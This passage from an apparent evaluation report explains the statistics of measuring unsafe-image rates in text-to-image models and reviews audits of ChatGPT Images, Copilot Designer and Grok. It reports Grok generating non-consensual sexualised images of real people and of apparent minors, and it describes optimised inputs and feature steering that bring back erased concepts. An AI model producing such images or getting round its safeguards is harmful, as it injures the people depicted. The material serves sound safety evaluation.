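| Ordinary scenes composed correctly | 60 | 58 | 57 | 15 |

Measure B is the only one of the three that works on both kinds of prompt and leaves the model usable, but it has the highest inappropriate rate in the first row. A developer who looked only at that row would choose Measure A, which fails on most reworded prompts, or Measure C, which makes the model unusable.

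## What a sample of generated images can prove

Suppose a developer erases the combination of a child and wine from an image model and tests the result with the design that Nie and colleagues used: 99 other descriptions of underage drinking, with five seeds each. Raters find the theme in 50 of the 495 images, an inappropriate rate of 10.1%. Using different seeds or descriptions, or repeating the fine-tuning, would have given a slightly different count. The 10.1% is therefore an estimate, and its value as evidence depends on how much it could have varied by chance. This uncertainty exists even if every verdict is correct, and correcting for a judge's mistakes adds more.

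### The interval around 10.1%

If the images were independent, the Wilson interval would give the range of true rates that fit the count reasonably well. Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of images, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

interval = [p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

The 95% Wilson interval for 50 inappropriate images in 495 runs from 7.7% to 13.1%. If many teams repeated the test and calculated this interval, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. A simpler formula, p ± z √(p(1 − p)/n), gives almost the same answer here but fails near zero. If a test finds no inappropriate images, the simpler formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, as if the result were certain. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (Lanyon, Finke and colleagues, 2025) suggests Wilson intervals as one remedy for rates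 close to 0% or 100%.

But the 495 images are not independent, because each of the 99 descriptions was used to generate five of them. Some descriptions may produce the theme with nearly every seed and others with almost none. If the images were independent, we would expect the 50 images showing the theme to come from about 41 descriptions. If they all came from just ten descriptions, with all five seeds each, the extra seeds would have added no information, and the developer's result would effectively be 10 in 99.

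The within-prompt correlation, ρ, measures this. It is 0 if one image's verdict doesn't help to predict the verdicts on other images from the same prompt, and 1 if images from the same prompt always get the same verdict. With m images per prompt, the variance of the estimated rate is larger than for independent images by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With five images per prompt and a correlation of 0.5 between images from the same prompt, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. The 495 images then give as much information as 495 ÷ 3 = 165 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 6.4% and 15.6%.

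The assumed correlation of 0.5 is realistic. Xue and colleagues reported that 24.7% of FLUX.1 Dev's images were flagged as unsafe and that 54.0% of prompts produced at least one flagged image. If the ten images per prompt had been independent, 94% of prompts would have done so. The beta-binomial distribution, a standard model for rates that vary from prompt to prompt, reproduces both reported figures with a correlation of almost exactly 0.5. The correlation could differ after erasure, so evaluators should estimate it from their own results.

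Researchers who test language models have the same problem when they ask for several answers to each question. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives standard-error formulas that account for such clusters. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes software for these calculations, the corrected standard errors can be more than three times as large as the usual ones.

### More prompts or more seeds

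The design effect also shows where to spend a limited budget. The table assumes a correlation of 0.5 throughout.

| Prompts | Images per prompt | Total images | Equivalent independent images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1 | 99 | 99 |
| 99 | 5 | 495 | 165 |
| 99 | 10 | 990 | 180 |
| 99 | 100 | 9,900 | 196 |
| 495 | 1 | 495 | 495 |

Increasing the seeds per prompt from five to ten adds little to the effective sample size (last column), which cannot exceed 198 with only 99 prompts, however many seeds are used. Using a different prompt for each of the original 495 images triples the effective sample size.

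Experiments on image quality also show that a test needs enough prompts. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) repeatedly drew small sets from 1,000 captions and found that ranking four models consistently took more than 100 captions. *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (2025) removed concepts from its test at random. The conclusions held with 74 concepts, but with far fewer, the data no longer showed a significant difference between Google's Imagen 3 and Imagen 2.5.

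Many seeds per prompt are still useful for finding which prompts fail. But even 20 images give only a rough failure rate for a single prompt. If the prompt fails half the time, the confidence interval extends more than 20 percentage points either way.

*VisualPrompter* (2025) repeated a test of over a thousand prompts with five seeds, *WISE* (2025) also used five, and both found very stable scores. We would expect this when the prompts stay the same, because the differences between seeds average out over many prompts. As *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026) points out for tests of vision-language models, variation between seeds is not a confidence interval for the score, since it leaves out the larger uncertainty from the choice of test items.

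Images can also be related in ways that the within-prompt correlation misses. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* found that certain seeds consistently produce grey images or large areas of sky, so images from different prompts may resemble each other if they share a seed. Two prompts can also be almost the same request, such as "a child drinking wine" and "a young person drinking from a wine glass", and a model that fails on one will probably fail on the other. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) treats all paraphrases of a question as one cluster, and evaluators could do the same with descriptions of the same scene.

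### Comparing two methods

Suppose the developer tests two erasure methods, A and B, on the same prompts and seeds. Method A produces 50 inappropriate images (10.1%) and Method B produces 70 (14.1%). If these were separate samples of independent images, the 95% confidence interval for the difference of 4.0 percentage points would run from just below 0 to 8.1, so the difference could be due to chance.

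Matching each image from Method A with the image from Method B that has the same prompt and seed gives more information:

| | B inappropriate | B harmless |
|---|---|---|
| A inappropriate | 30 | 20 |
| A harmless | 40 | 405 |

The 435 pairs with the same verdict for both methods don't help to decide which is better. Of the other 60 pairs, Method B did worse in 40 and Method A in 20. If the methods were equally good, each of these pairs would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 1% of the time (McNemar's test). Pairing narrows the interval for the difference to between 1.0 and 7.1 percentage points, because it removes the variation that both methods share.

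However, McNemar's test treats the 495 pairs as independent, although each prompt supplies five of them. If this doubles the variance of the difference, the interval becomes −0.3 to 8.3 points and includes zero again. A safer method is to calculate one difference per prompt, such as three inappropriate images with Method B minus one with Method A, and analyse the 99 differences. Alternatively, a bootstrap over prompts draws 99 prompts at random from the original 99, allowing repeats and keeping each prompt's ten images together. It recalculates the difference, repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

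*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), a comparison of ways to improve image generators, is a good example of how to compare models on the same prompts. It uses a bootstrap over prompts, with the same resampled prompts for every model, and exact versions of McNemar's test. *ImagenWorld* (2026) averages three raters' scores for each image, then compares models on the same items.

A paired comparison is fair only if the other settings also match. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) reused the same seeds with different numbers of denoising steps. In versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX Dev with safety measures against nudity, cutting the number of steps to 16 raised the rate at which NudeNet flagged images by about 10% on average. A developer who tests one method with 50 steps and another with 16 could mistake the effect of the step count for a difference between the methods.

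### Fifty comparisons at once

Nie and colleagues compared COGFD with five other methods on ten themes, which makes 50 comparisons. If all the methods were equally good and each test had a 5% chance of a false positive, we would expect 2.5 false positives. If the tests were also independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. A single comparison then counts as a finding only if chance would produce a difference at least that large less than 0.1% of the time. The 40-to-20 split above would fail this test even if all the pairs were independent. Other corrections, such as limiting the expected share of reported findings that are false, are less strict. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared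 six language models on 1,497 shared questions and found that claims about their ranking held up only when the analysis used both pairing and a correction for multiple comparisons.

This problem affects claims about single themes more than COGFD's overall lead, which is too consistent to be luck. The five comparisons within a theme all use the same COGFD count, so an unusually good count would put COGFD ahead of all five rivals at once. The bar charts have no error bars, so readers can't tell from them whether COGFD beats UCE on underage drinking. Researchers can avoid much of the problem by choosing one main comparison before they see the results.

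### Another run of the same method

An interval calculated from a sample of images describes only the edited model that generated them. Running the same method again may produce a different model, because fine-tuning involves random choices. With COGFD, GPT-4 may also write a different list of combinations each time.

In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained 25 image models with the same recipe and calculated FID ten times for each, using new images every time. The standard deviation was 0.44 between models but only 0.14 between sets of images from one model. Generating more images reduces only the variation between sets. They recommend treating FID gaps below about 1.3% as inconclusive. They trained their models from scratch, so the variation between models may be smaller when every run starts from the same finished model, as in concept erasure.

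Suppose five runs of an erasure method produce inappropriate images at rates of 4%, 7%, 10%, 13% and 16%. The average is 10%, with a 95% interval from about 4% to 16%. A team that did only the first run could report 4%, and generating many images in that run would make the figure look precise.

Training runs don't always differ this much. When Friedrich and colleagues retrained three of their models with another seed, the unsafe rates changed by no more than 0.4 percentage points. Lanyon and colleagues trained image classifiers from 75 different seeds, made them forget a category, and found that the variation depends strongly on the forgetting method. With one method, accuracy on the forgotten category had a standard deviation of about 21 points between classifiers, while with another it hardly varied.

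The first of these methods always gives the same result from the same classifier, so repeating only the forgetting step would have shown no variation. UCE also calculates its new weights directly, so repeating it on Stable Diffusion 1.5 would provide little evidence of how well it works on another model. A developer who wants to release that one edited model doesn't need such evidence, but anyone making a general claim about UCE does.

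The result also depends on when training stops. *A Unified Framework for Diffusion Model Unlearning with f-Divergence* (2025) fine-tuned models for between 500 and 5,000 steps and found that longer training erased concepts more thoroughly. The change can be sudden. *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) gradually blended an original model's weights with those of its edited version. A classifier recognised the erased concept in nearly 100% of the images over most of the range, and then the figure dropped sharply to 0%. If fine-tuning behaves similarly, a method that stops just before the drop will appear not to work, even though a little more training would have brought the figure close to zero.

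In the charts where Nie and colleagues track fine-tuning, COGFD and FMN run for 150 steps, CA for 210, ESD for 540 and SALUN for 600. Using the same number of steps for every method would not have been fairer, because a step does something different in each one. It would be fairer to train with each method until it caused the same damage to harmless images, and then compare the rates of inappropriate images.

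Developers should not use the same images both to choose when to stop training and to report the result. Suppose a model's true rate of inappropriate images stays at 2%, and a developer checks 100 new images at each of ten points during training. The chance that at least one check finds no inappropriate images is 76%. A developer who stopped at that check and reported 0% would understate the true rate because of chance.

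### Prompts that passed a filter

Researchers often keep only prompts that have already produced a harmful image, as Nie and colleagues did for HarmfulCmb, and this raises the starting rate. Suppose half of the candidate prompts produce the theme with 80% of seeds and the other half with 20%, for an average of 50%. If the researchers generate one image per prompt and keep the prompts whose image shows the theme, four fifths of the prompts they keep will come from the 80% group, and the average rate will rise to 68%.

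The images used for the selection all show the theme, so the starting rate measured on them would be 100%. With new seeds, the rate would fall to 68% even without a safety measure, and a careless evaluator could report the drop as a 32% reduction. To avoid this, evaluators have to test the unedited model with new seeds too.

Stricter filters raise the starting rate further. According to *InGuard* (2026), a paper from Alibaba, the prompt collection Six-CD keeps a prompt only if at least four of its five images are unsafe. In the example above, this rule would raise the average to 79%. But a high rate on one model may not hold for others. When the Alibaba team ran Six-CD's sexual prompts on five newer models, a vision-language model flagged between 11% and 55% of each model's images, compared with 3% to 16% for the sexual prompts in I2P. Using a different judge may explain part of the drop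 from Six-CD's original rate, but the same judge scored all five models, so it doesn't explain the large differences between them.

Selection makes comparisons between different base models unfair, but it doesn't invalidate a comparison between an edited model and its unedited version on the same prompts.

### Three different rates

*SPOT* (2026), which proposes a way of making prompts safer, treats a model's overall unsafety as an average over a population of prompts. If u(c) is the probability that prompt c produces an inappropriate image, and w(c) is the weight of that prompt, the rate is:

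rate = sum of w(c) × u(c) over all prompts

Changing the weights gives three different rates, which people easily confuse:

- **The rate on the test set** gives each of the 99 prompts the same weight. Only the seeds are a matter of chance, so with a correlation of 0.5, the interval for the invented result is about 8.2% to 12.0%.
- **The rate for the theme** covers every way of describing underage drinking. The wider interval, 6.4% to 15.6%, applies only if the 99 prompts are like a random sample of these descriptions.
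- **The rate in use** weights each prompt by how often people enter it, and also depends on the filters and refusals around the model.

Without a complete list of descriptions, no one can draw a random sample for the theme. HarmfulCmb may be missing whole groups of prompts, such as those in slang or other languages. A confidence interval can't account for such gaps. The best an evaluator can do is list the kinds of wording, ages, drinks and settings that should count, and sample from each.

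The rate in use can be very different from the other two. Suppose one request in 10,000 is about underage drinking, and 10% of those produce an inappropriate image. Among the remaining requests, such as those for family dinners, 0.01% produce one by accident. A million requests then yield about 10 inappropriate images from prompts about the theme and 100 from ordinary prompts. A safety measure that prevented all of the first group and none of the second would reduce the total by only 9%.

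Many tests deliberately exclude the conditions of ordinary use. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* ran seven models on 1,184 prompts that researchers had chosen to draw out unsafe images, with all external safety mechanisms switched off. This is a sensible way to study what the models themselves tend to produce, but it doesn't measure how often customers see unsafe images.

### When no inappropriate image appears

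Suppose none of the developer's 495 images show underage drinking. If the images are independent and the true rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)⁴⁹⁵. That probability falls to 5% when p is about 0.6%, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that. If the sample provides only as much information as 165 independent images, the upper limit is 1.8%. The developer can't tell from the images which limit is right, because a set with no failures gives no information about whether failures cluster by prompt.

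In the worst case, a few prompts fail with every seed and the rest never fail. The 99 prompts then count as only 99 observations, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 3%. Showing that a rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 independent images with no failures.

### Suppression and removal

Even a rate of zero on ordinary prompts would not prove that the model can no longer draw the concept. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) distinguish two possibilities. The edited model may have lost the ability to draw the concept, or it may keep that ability but be steered away from the concept when a prompt names it. If the erased concept is dogs, an ordinary prompt for a dog produces a picture without one in both cases.

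The researchers erased ten objects and three art styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with seven methods. They tested the models with ordinary prompts and with inputs optimised to bring the erased concept back. The table shows, in percentages, how often a classifier recognised the erased concept and how often it recognised unrelated concepts that the models should have kept. RECE and STEREO search for inputs that could bring the concept back and erase those too, while gradient ascent directly trains the model to make the concept less likely.

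| Method | Erased concept, ordinary prompts | Erased concept, optimised inputs | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 75.0 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 71.7 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 71.3 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 70.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 52.2 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 52.8 |

All six methods look successful on ordinary prompts, where they differ by less than five points, but they differ by about 70 points on optimised inputs. The two most resistant methods also did the most damage to unrelated concepts. Testing with a single attack is also incomplete. When the edited models finished pictures that the original model had begun, the erased concept appeared in up to 21% of STEREO's images. But the unfinished pictures already contained traces of the concept, so this result doesn't prove that STEREO's model had kept it.

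Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, tested whether erased concepts could be recovered from the edited models. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of them active at a time. They identified features that responded to a concept in the original model but less strongly after erasure, then strengthened those features in the edited model and checked whether the concept returned. Across six erasure methods and 13 concepts, erasure had worked well enough to test recovery in 67 of the 78 pairs of method and concept. The concept returned in 40 of those 67, including 26 of the 28 pairs for objects and nudity but only 14 of the 39 for art styles and copyrighted material.

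The figure of 40 shows how choices made after seeing the data can improve a result. The researchers used two rules for choosing where in the network to intervene. One succeeded in 22 pairs and the other in 37, and the 40 counts every pair where at least one worked. They call these results exploratory. They also ran a new test on cats erased with UCE, with the procedure fixed in advance. A detector found cats in 7 of 48 images, compared with none of 48 when they strengthened random features. This difference of about 15 percentage points is a real effect, but it is smaller than the 20 points they had required in the main experiment.

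It is also unclear how much of each concept was still in the edited model, because the strength and direction of the change came from the original model. In an earlier version of the test, the same kind of intervention put cats into 29 of 40 images whose prompts asked for dogs. The intervention may therefore have supplied some of the missing content, and the researchers leave open how much information survives erasure. As they also write, a failed attempt is "never a certificate that the concept is gone".

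Erased concepts can also come back by accident. *Unstable Unlearning* (2024) reports that after MACE had erased cars from Stable Diffusion 1.4, further fine-tuning brought them back, even for a harmless prompt for an aeroplane. But a higher unsafe rate after fine-tuning does not always mean that a hidden concept has returned. Friedrich and colleagues trained a model without any images that their judge had flagged, then fine-tuned it on only safe images, and its unsafe rate still rose by 8.7 percentage points.

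None of these experiments erased a combination such as a child and wine, and complete removal may not be a sensible goal for one. A model that can still draw children and wine, and can combine several things in a scene, has most of what it needs to draw a child with wine. For such themes, a safety measure can realistically aim only to suppress the images, and a test can only estimate how well it does so for particular prompts, settings and model versions.

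## Tests of products in use

The experiments so far mostly tested models that researchers could download, edit and run as often as they liked. Most people instead use a service such as ChatGPT, which adds refusals and filters to the image model that outsiders can't switch off. Evidence about such services comes from developers' own tests, outside audits, and users who report the images they received.

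### OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT

When someone asks ChatGPT for a picture, a language model first checks the request against OpenAI's policies and can refuse it. A second model then checks the text and any uploaded pictures, and checks the finished image before the user sees it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) gives results for this whole system with two versions of the image generator, Sunburst and Flare. OpenAI released Images 2.6 in November.

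OpenAI designed the prompts to produce images that break its rules, and an automated judge labelled the results. Each prompt led to a safe image, a block with no image, or an unsafe image shown to the user. OpenAI compared the new versions with the older ChatGPT Images 2.0 on the same prompts. The table gives the percentage of prompts that led to an unsafe image being shown, for eight of the ten rows in the card.

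| Prompts | Images 2.0 | 2.5 Flare | 2.5 Sunburst |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.64 | 1.41 | 1.09 |
| Sexual | 2.07 | 1.04 | 0.52 |
| Violence and gore | 1.93 | 1.93 | 0.64 |
| Extremism | 2.56 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Self-harm | 1.51 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| Abuse | 2.54 | 2.54 | 1.69 |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 2.45 | 3.27 | 2.86 |
| Other, such as religious figures | 2.08 | 1.53 | 1.64 |

Sunburst's overall rate is a third lower than that of Images 2.0, but no difference in this table is statistically significant by the test OpenAI uses, the exact McNemar test.

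The percentages are based on very few images. OpenAI doesn't publish the number of prompts, but the smallest numbers that reproduce its percentages are 39 prompts for extremism and 193 for sexual content. If those are right, sexual content fell from four images to one (2.07% to 0.52%), and extremism fell from one image to none. Even with no unsafe images from 39 independent prompts, the true rate could be as high as 7.4%.

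The same reasoning suggests about 3,000 prompts in total, with roughly 50 unsafe images from Images 2.0 and 34 from Sunburst. McNemar's test ignores prompts on which both systems fail, so the difference would have been significant if the two had failed on more than about ten of the same prompts. It was not significant, so they must have failed mostly on different prompts. This is a reason to doubt that one attempt per prompt can identify the dangerous prompts.

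The only significant changes were in how often the system blocked a prompt or produced a safe image. Images 2.0 blocked 23.1% of the prompts, while the new versions, Sunburst and Flare, blocked 21.9% and 19.2% and produced correspondingly more safe images.

The three outcomes also show that the system handles sexual and hate prompts differently. With Sunburst, it blocked 89.1% of the sexual prompts and produced a safe image for 10.4%. It blocked 11.9% of the hate prompts and produced a safe image for 87.7%. For sexual prompts, a low rate of unsafe images therefore depends much more on the filters, while for hate prompts it depends mainly on what the generator draws.

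Without filters, Sunburst's rate of unsafe images would have been at most about 23%, apart from errors by the judge. This upper limit assumes that every blocked prompt would have produced an unsafe image, in which case the filters caught 95% of the unsafe images. But some of the blocked prompts might have produced harmless pictures, and the system refuses some requests before it generates anything.

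Those errors matter more when the measured rate is this low. Suppose 1% of the images in Sunburst's "safe" group were unsafe but the judge labeled them safe. That group covers 77% of the prompts, so the true rate would be about 1.9% instead of 1.1%. Such mistakes are plausible if the judge and the filter have similar weaknesses. OpenAI acknowledges that the automatic labels may contain errors, but it doesn't identify the judge or compare its labels with human labels.

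The comparison with Images 2.0 also differs from one with an unedited model because both the generator and the safeguards changed between versions. The results therefore can't show the separate effect of either change. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* describes a thinking mode that can search the web and make several images from one prompt, but OpenAI doesn't specify in the later card whether the baseline used this mode.

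### What the developers leave out

None of the nine categories in OpenAI's card is for minors, weapons or alcohol. An image of a teenager with a gun might belong under violence or wrongdoing, and one of a teenager with a beer could belong under wrongdoing or in none of the categories. OpenAI mentions "multiple evaluation stacks for higher-risk categories around minors" but publishes no results from them.

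The card also gives no rate for over-refusal, the blocking of harmless requests. All the prompts in the test were meant to produce violating images, so a system that refused everything would have scored a perfect 0%. OpenAI (2025) measured refusals of harmless requests alongside unsafe output for GPT-4o's image generator, in an addendum to that model's system card. Without such a figure for Images 2.5, nobody outside the company can tell whether the safeguards also block harmless requests, such as those for pictures of family dinners or muskets in a museum.

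The published rates also do not apply to ordinary use, as OpenAI warns. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that people create 4 billion images a week with its products. Multiplying that by 1.09% gives about 44 million unsafe images a week, which would be correct only if every request were as provocative as the test prompts. OpenAI could use its traffic to estimate the share of requests that are that provocative, which would be more useful to the public than more precise test results.

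Google also relies on tests that it runs or organises itself. *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image*, Google DeepMind's model card for a recent image generator, describes evaluations and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system produce output it should not. The company worked with its internal safety and responsibility teams and used the results to improve the model and make decisions about it.

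According to Google's card, the model occasionally confuses positions such as left and right. This limitation has nothing to do with policy, but it could give a child the wrong drink in a picture of a harmless scene.

### The Copilot Designer case

Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, spent months testing Copilot Designer, the company's image generator, which used OpenAI's technology. According to Windows Central, he first warned Microsoft about violent and sexual images in December 2023. He met Senate staff in February 2024, and on 6 March he wrote to Microsoft's board and to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. The FTC confirmed receiving his letter but would not comment further, according to an Associated Press report published by Fortune (2024).

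GZERO Media reports that the images included teenagers with assault rifles and underage drinking, two themes that HarmfulCmb later covered. It also lists drug use and sexualised pictures of women in violent scenes. The television network CNBC tried Copilot and got similar results.

Jones wanted Microsoft to withdraw the product until it had better safeguards. In his letter to the FTC, quoted in Engadget's *Microsoft engineer who raised concerns about Copilot image creator pens letter*, he wrote that Microsoft had refused. He had raised similar concerns in January about OpenAI's DALL·E 3, and alleged that Microsoft's lawyers had blocked his attempts to make them public. He told CNBC, "There were not very many limits on what that model was capable of" (IT Brew, 2024).

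Two days after the letters, CNBC reported that Microsoft had begun to block some of the prompts. Copilot now refused requests for images of teenagers or children with assault rifles. Other problems remained, including pictures of copyrighted characters and violent images from prompts that did not ask for violence.

Jones and CNBC's reporters chose the prompts and judged the images themselves. They had good reason to publish the failures, and the articles give no count of the attempts that produced nothing objectionable, so readers can't calculate the inappropriate rate from them. The case is still evidence that Copilot could produce such images, since a single image is enough to show that. CNBC also reproduced the problem, which makes it unlikely that Jones had found a fault peculiar to his account.

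Comparing results on the blocked prompts before and after the block doesn't measure the overall reduction either. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common ways to ask for a picture of a teenager with a rifle, and an image generator produces such a picture for 400 of them. A user reports five of those 400, and the developer blocks them. On those five prompts, the rate would fall from 100% to zero, but across all 1,000 it would fall only from 40% to 39.5%.

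The block would achieve more if many people used those five prompts. If they made up half of all requests for the theme, blocking them would cut the share of those requests that produce it from about 70% to 20%. The developer would know how common the prompts were, unlike the engineer and the reporters. But users might reword refused requests, and some of these would then no longer be blocked.

To measure how Microsoft's change affected images of teenagers with guns, someone would have had to enter a fixed set of other prompts on that theme, along with similar but harmless prompts, before and after the change.

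### Audits with prompts from researchers

An outside audit can use prompts that the developer did not choose and may not have prepared for. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) compared two commercial image generators on T2ISafety, an existing benchmark. Google's Nano Banana Pro gave safe results in 52% of cases and Seedream 4.5 in 40%. Both did worst on violent and disturbing content.

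The services also failed in different ways. *A Safety Report* describes Nano Banana Pro as quietly altering prompts to make the pictures safer. Seedream either blocks a request or, when its filters miss one, tends to produce a highly toxic or disturbing image. For a prompt about underage drinking, Nano Banana Pro might produce a teenager with orange juice, while Seedream might produce either no picture or a teenager with beer. A single safe rate combines these outcomes, although the orange juice could annoy someone with a legitimate request.

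The rates of unsafe results for Nano Banana Pro (48%) and OpenAI (1.09%) come from tests with different prompts and judges, so they don't show which product is safer.

Small audits are even harder to interpret. *Safety Evaluation of Google’s Gemini Nano Banana Image Model* (2025) reports a test of an earlier Google image generator, which produced 21 images in 24 attempts across eight cases. Two people classified each image as safe, suggestive or explicit. They judged 19 images unsafe, 12 of them suggestive and seven explicit.

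From these counts, one could report any of three rates:

- 90%, for 19 unsafe images among the 21 images produced
- 79%, for 19 unsafe images among the 24 attempts, which counts an attempt without an image as safe, as OpenAI does
- 29%, for the seven explicit images among the 24 attempts

Some of the eight cases were attempts to trick the system, so even the lowest of these rates may not be typical of ordinary requests. The audit also did not compare the system with an earlier version or an unfiltered model. It is still useful evidence that the safeguards could fail repeatedly, and a developer could rerun the cases after a change to check whether those particular failures still occur.

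### Counting what Grok's users made

The best-known audits of an image generator counted pictures that users had made. In late December 2025, people on the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to edit photographs of real people into sexualised images, which Grok posted publicly. Two non-profit organisations collected samples of Grok's images. Because users chose the prompts, the results come closer to the rate of inappropriate images in actual use than any test with invented prompts.

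The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which campaigns against online abuse, drew a random sample of 20,000 images from about 4.6 million that Grok had posted over 11 days from 29 December. It classified them with the help of AI and extrapolated to the whole period. It estimated that Grok had posted about 3 million sexualised images, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children.

The extrapolation is simple multiplication. Three million is 65% of 4.6 million, so about 13,000 images in the sample must have counted as sexualised. The 23,000 images of apparent children are 0.5% of the total, which corresponds to about 100 images in the sample:

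estimated total = (images of the kind in the sample ÷ 20,000) × 4.6 million

Each image in the sample therefore stands for 230 others. If the sample was random and the labels were correct, the 95% interval for images of apparent children runs from about 19,000 to 28,000. The estimate of 3 million is proportionally more precise, at about 30,000 (1%) either way, because the sample contained many more of those images.

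Labeling errors could affect the estimate more than chance variation in the sample. Some adults look younger than 18, and if 20 of the roughly 100 images counted as showing minors were of such adults, the estimate would be about 4,600 too high. It would be too low by the same amount if the classification missed 20 images of older teenagers. Apparent age is hard to judge even in an ordinary photograph, and an AI edit may change the face or body viewers rely on to judge it.

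AI Forensics, a European organisation that investigates algorithms, analysed more than 20,000 images that Grok had generated between 25 December and 1 January. It found people in minimal clothing in 53% of them, and people who appeared to be 18 or younger in 2%. The 2% is compatible with CCDH's 0.5% because AI Forensics included people who looked 18 and images that weren't sexualised, while CCDH counted only sexualised images of apparent children.

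Neither sample shows how often Grok refused requests, because a refusal leaves no image to collect. If users made 100 requests for sexualised images and 100 for other images, and Grok refused half of the first group, the published images would include 50 sexualised ones and 100 others. Sexualised images would then make up 33% of the total, although half of the requests for them succeeded. Both samples also came from public posts on X, so their results can't be extended to images that people made privately with Grok.

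### What happened after the restrictions

In January 2026, X first limited Grok's public image generation to paying users and then announced restrictions on editing pictures of real people. The two audits covered periods before the main restrictions, so their results could serve as a baseline. A comparison would require another random sample, drawn in the same way after the restrictions.

Such a comparison would need both a rate and a total. If limiting the tool to paying users cut the number of images by 90% but those users asked for the same things, the share of sexualised images would still be 65%, while the total would have fallen from 3 million to 300,000. The rate alone would show no effect, and readers who saw only the total might credit the filters with a reduction that came from the paywall.

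After X announced the restrictions, nine Reuters reporters gave Grok ordinary photographs of themselves and one another, all adults, and asked for sexualised versions. They often added that the person in the picture had not consented. Grok produced them for 45 of 55 prompts (82%) in a first round in mid-January, and for 29 of 43 (67%) in a second round near the end of the month.

The drop of 14 percentage points could easily be due to chance. If the prompts are treated as independent, the 95% interval runs from a rise of 3 points to a drop of 32. Both rounds took place after X had announced the restrictions, so comparing them doesn't show how much difference the restrictions made. Grok complied with most of the prompts in both rounds, so the restrictions did not reliably stop it.

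As in the Copilot case, the Reuters reporters chose the prompts and judged the results, but they also counted their failures, which makes their test repeatable. Their results still can't be compared with CCDH's 65%, because that figure is the share of published images in its sample that were sexualised, while Reuters measured the share of deliberate requests that succeeded.

### Sexual images of minors

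For most themes, a tester can generate images and count the inappropriate ones. Sexual images of minors are an exception, because producing them is a crime in many countries, even to evaluate a safety measure. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that possessing them is also a crime in most places. A researcher therefore can't lawfully generate the images needed to compare a safety measure with the unedited model.

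In November 2025, the United Kingdom's government proposed an exception in an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise selected organisations to test whether AI models can generate child sexual abuse images. The testers could include AI developers and child protection bodies such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds abuse images online and has them removed. The proposal also covered tests for extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. Authorised testers could check a model before its release instead of waiting for illegal images to appear online.

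Without such permission, testers have to measure something else, such as how well detectors work. These are programs that recognise abuse images after someone uploads or generates them. Specialised organisations can help test them because they already handle such material lawfully. OpenAI uses two kinds of detector on its services. One compares images with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, and the other, a classifier from the child-safety organisation Thorn, looks for images that nobody has catalogued. The classifier matters more for AI products because fingerprints are of little use against newly generated images.

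Developers have published little about how well these classifiers work. Tech Policy Press counts fewer than five commercial ones and argues that, because the market is small and the data is illegal, developers face many obstacles to rigorous testing and have few incentives to do it. In November 2026, OpenAI released its own classifier and, unusually, a model card with test results. Rodriguez and colleagues welcomed the card because platforms had previously had to rely on a few opaque products.

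OpenAI tested its classifier on images that users had uploaded. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), the company estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. If the old tool flagged 1,000 images, 300 of them abusive, the new one would flag 520 and still find about 300, so the share of correct flags would rise from 30% to about 58%. This agrees with OpenAI's statement that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse.

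This means fewer harmless pictures for reviewers to check, but it doesn't show how many abusive images both tools miss. Results from three companies that tried the classifier early are also hard to combine. At one, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material, which is a measure of precision. Another found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations, which is a measure of recall on a different kind of image. At the third, one flagged case in four led to a ban, a rate that depends on the company's rules as well as on the classifier.

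All these figures describe a detector. They don't measure how often any image generator produces such material, and that rate could be high or low with the same detector.

A developer can also disconnect the image generator and test only the first stage of a service, which refuses forbidden requests, so that the test produces no images. This measures how often the service detects forbidden requests, including reworded ones, but not what the generator would produce from the requests it misses.

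Another substitute is to test separately whether a model can draw adult nudity and whether it can draw clothed children. If it can do both, the developer has to assume that it may be able to combine them, because image models readily combine concepts they learned separately. If a safety measure has removed nudity altogether, the risk should be much lower, although the optimised prompts that recover other erased concepts might also recover nudity. Neither result measures how often the model would produce the forbidden combination.

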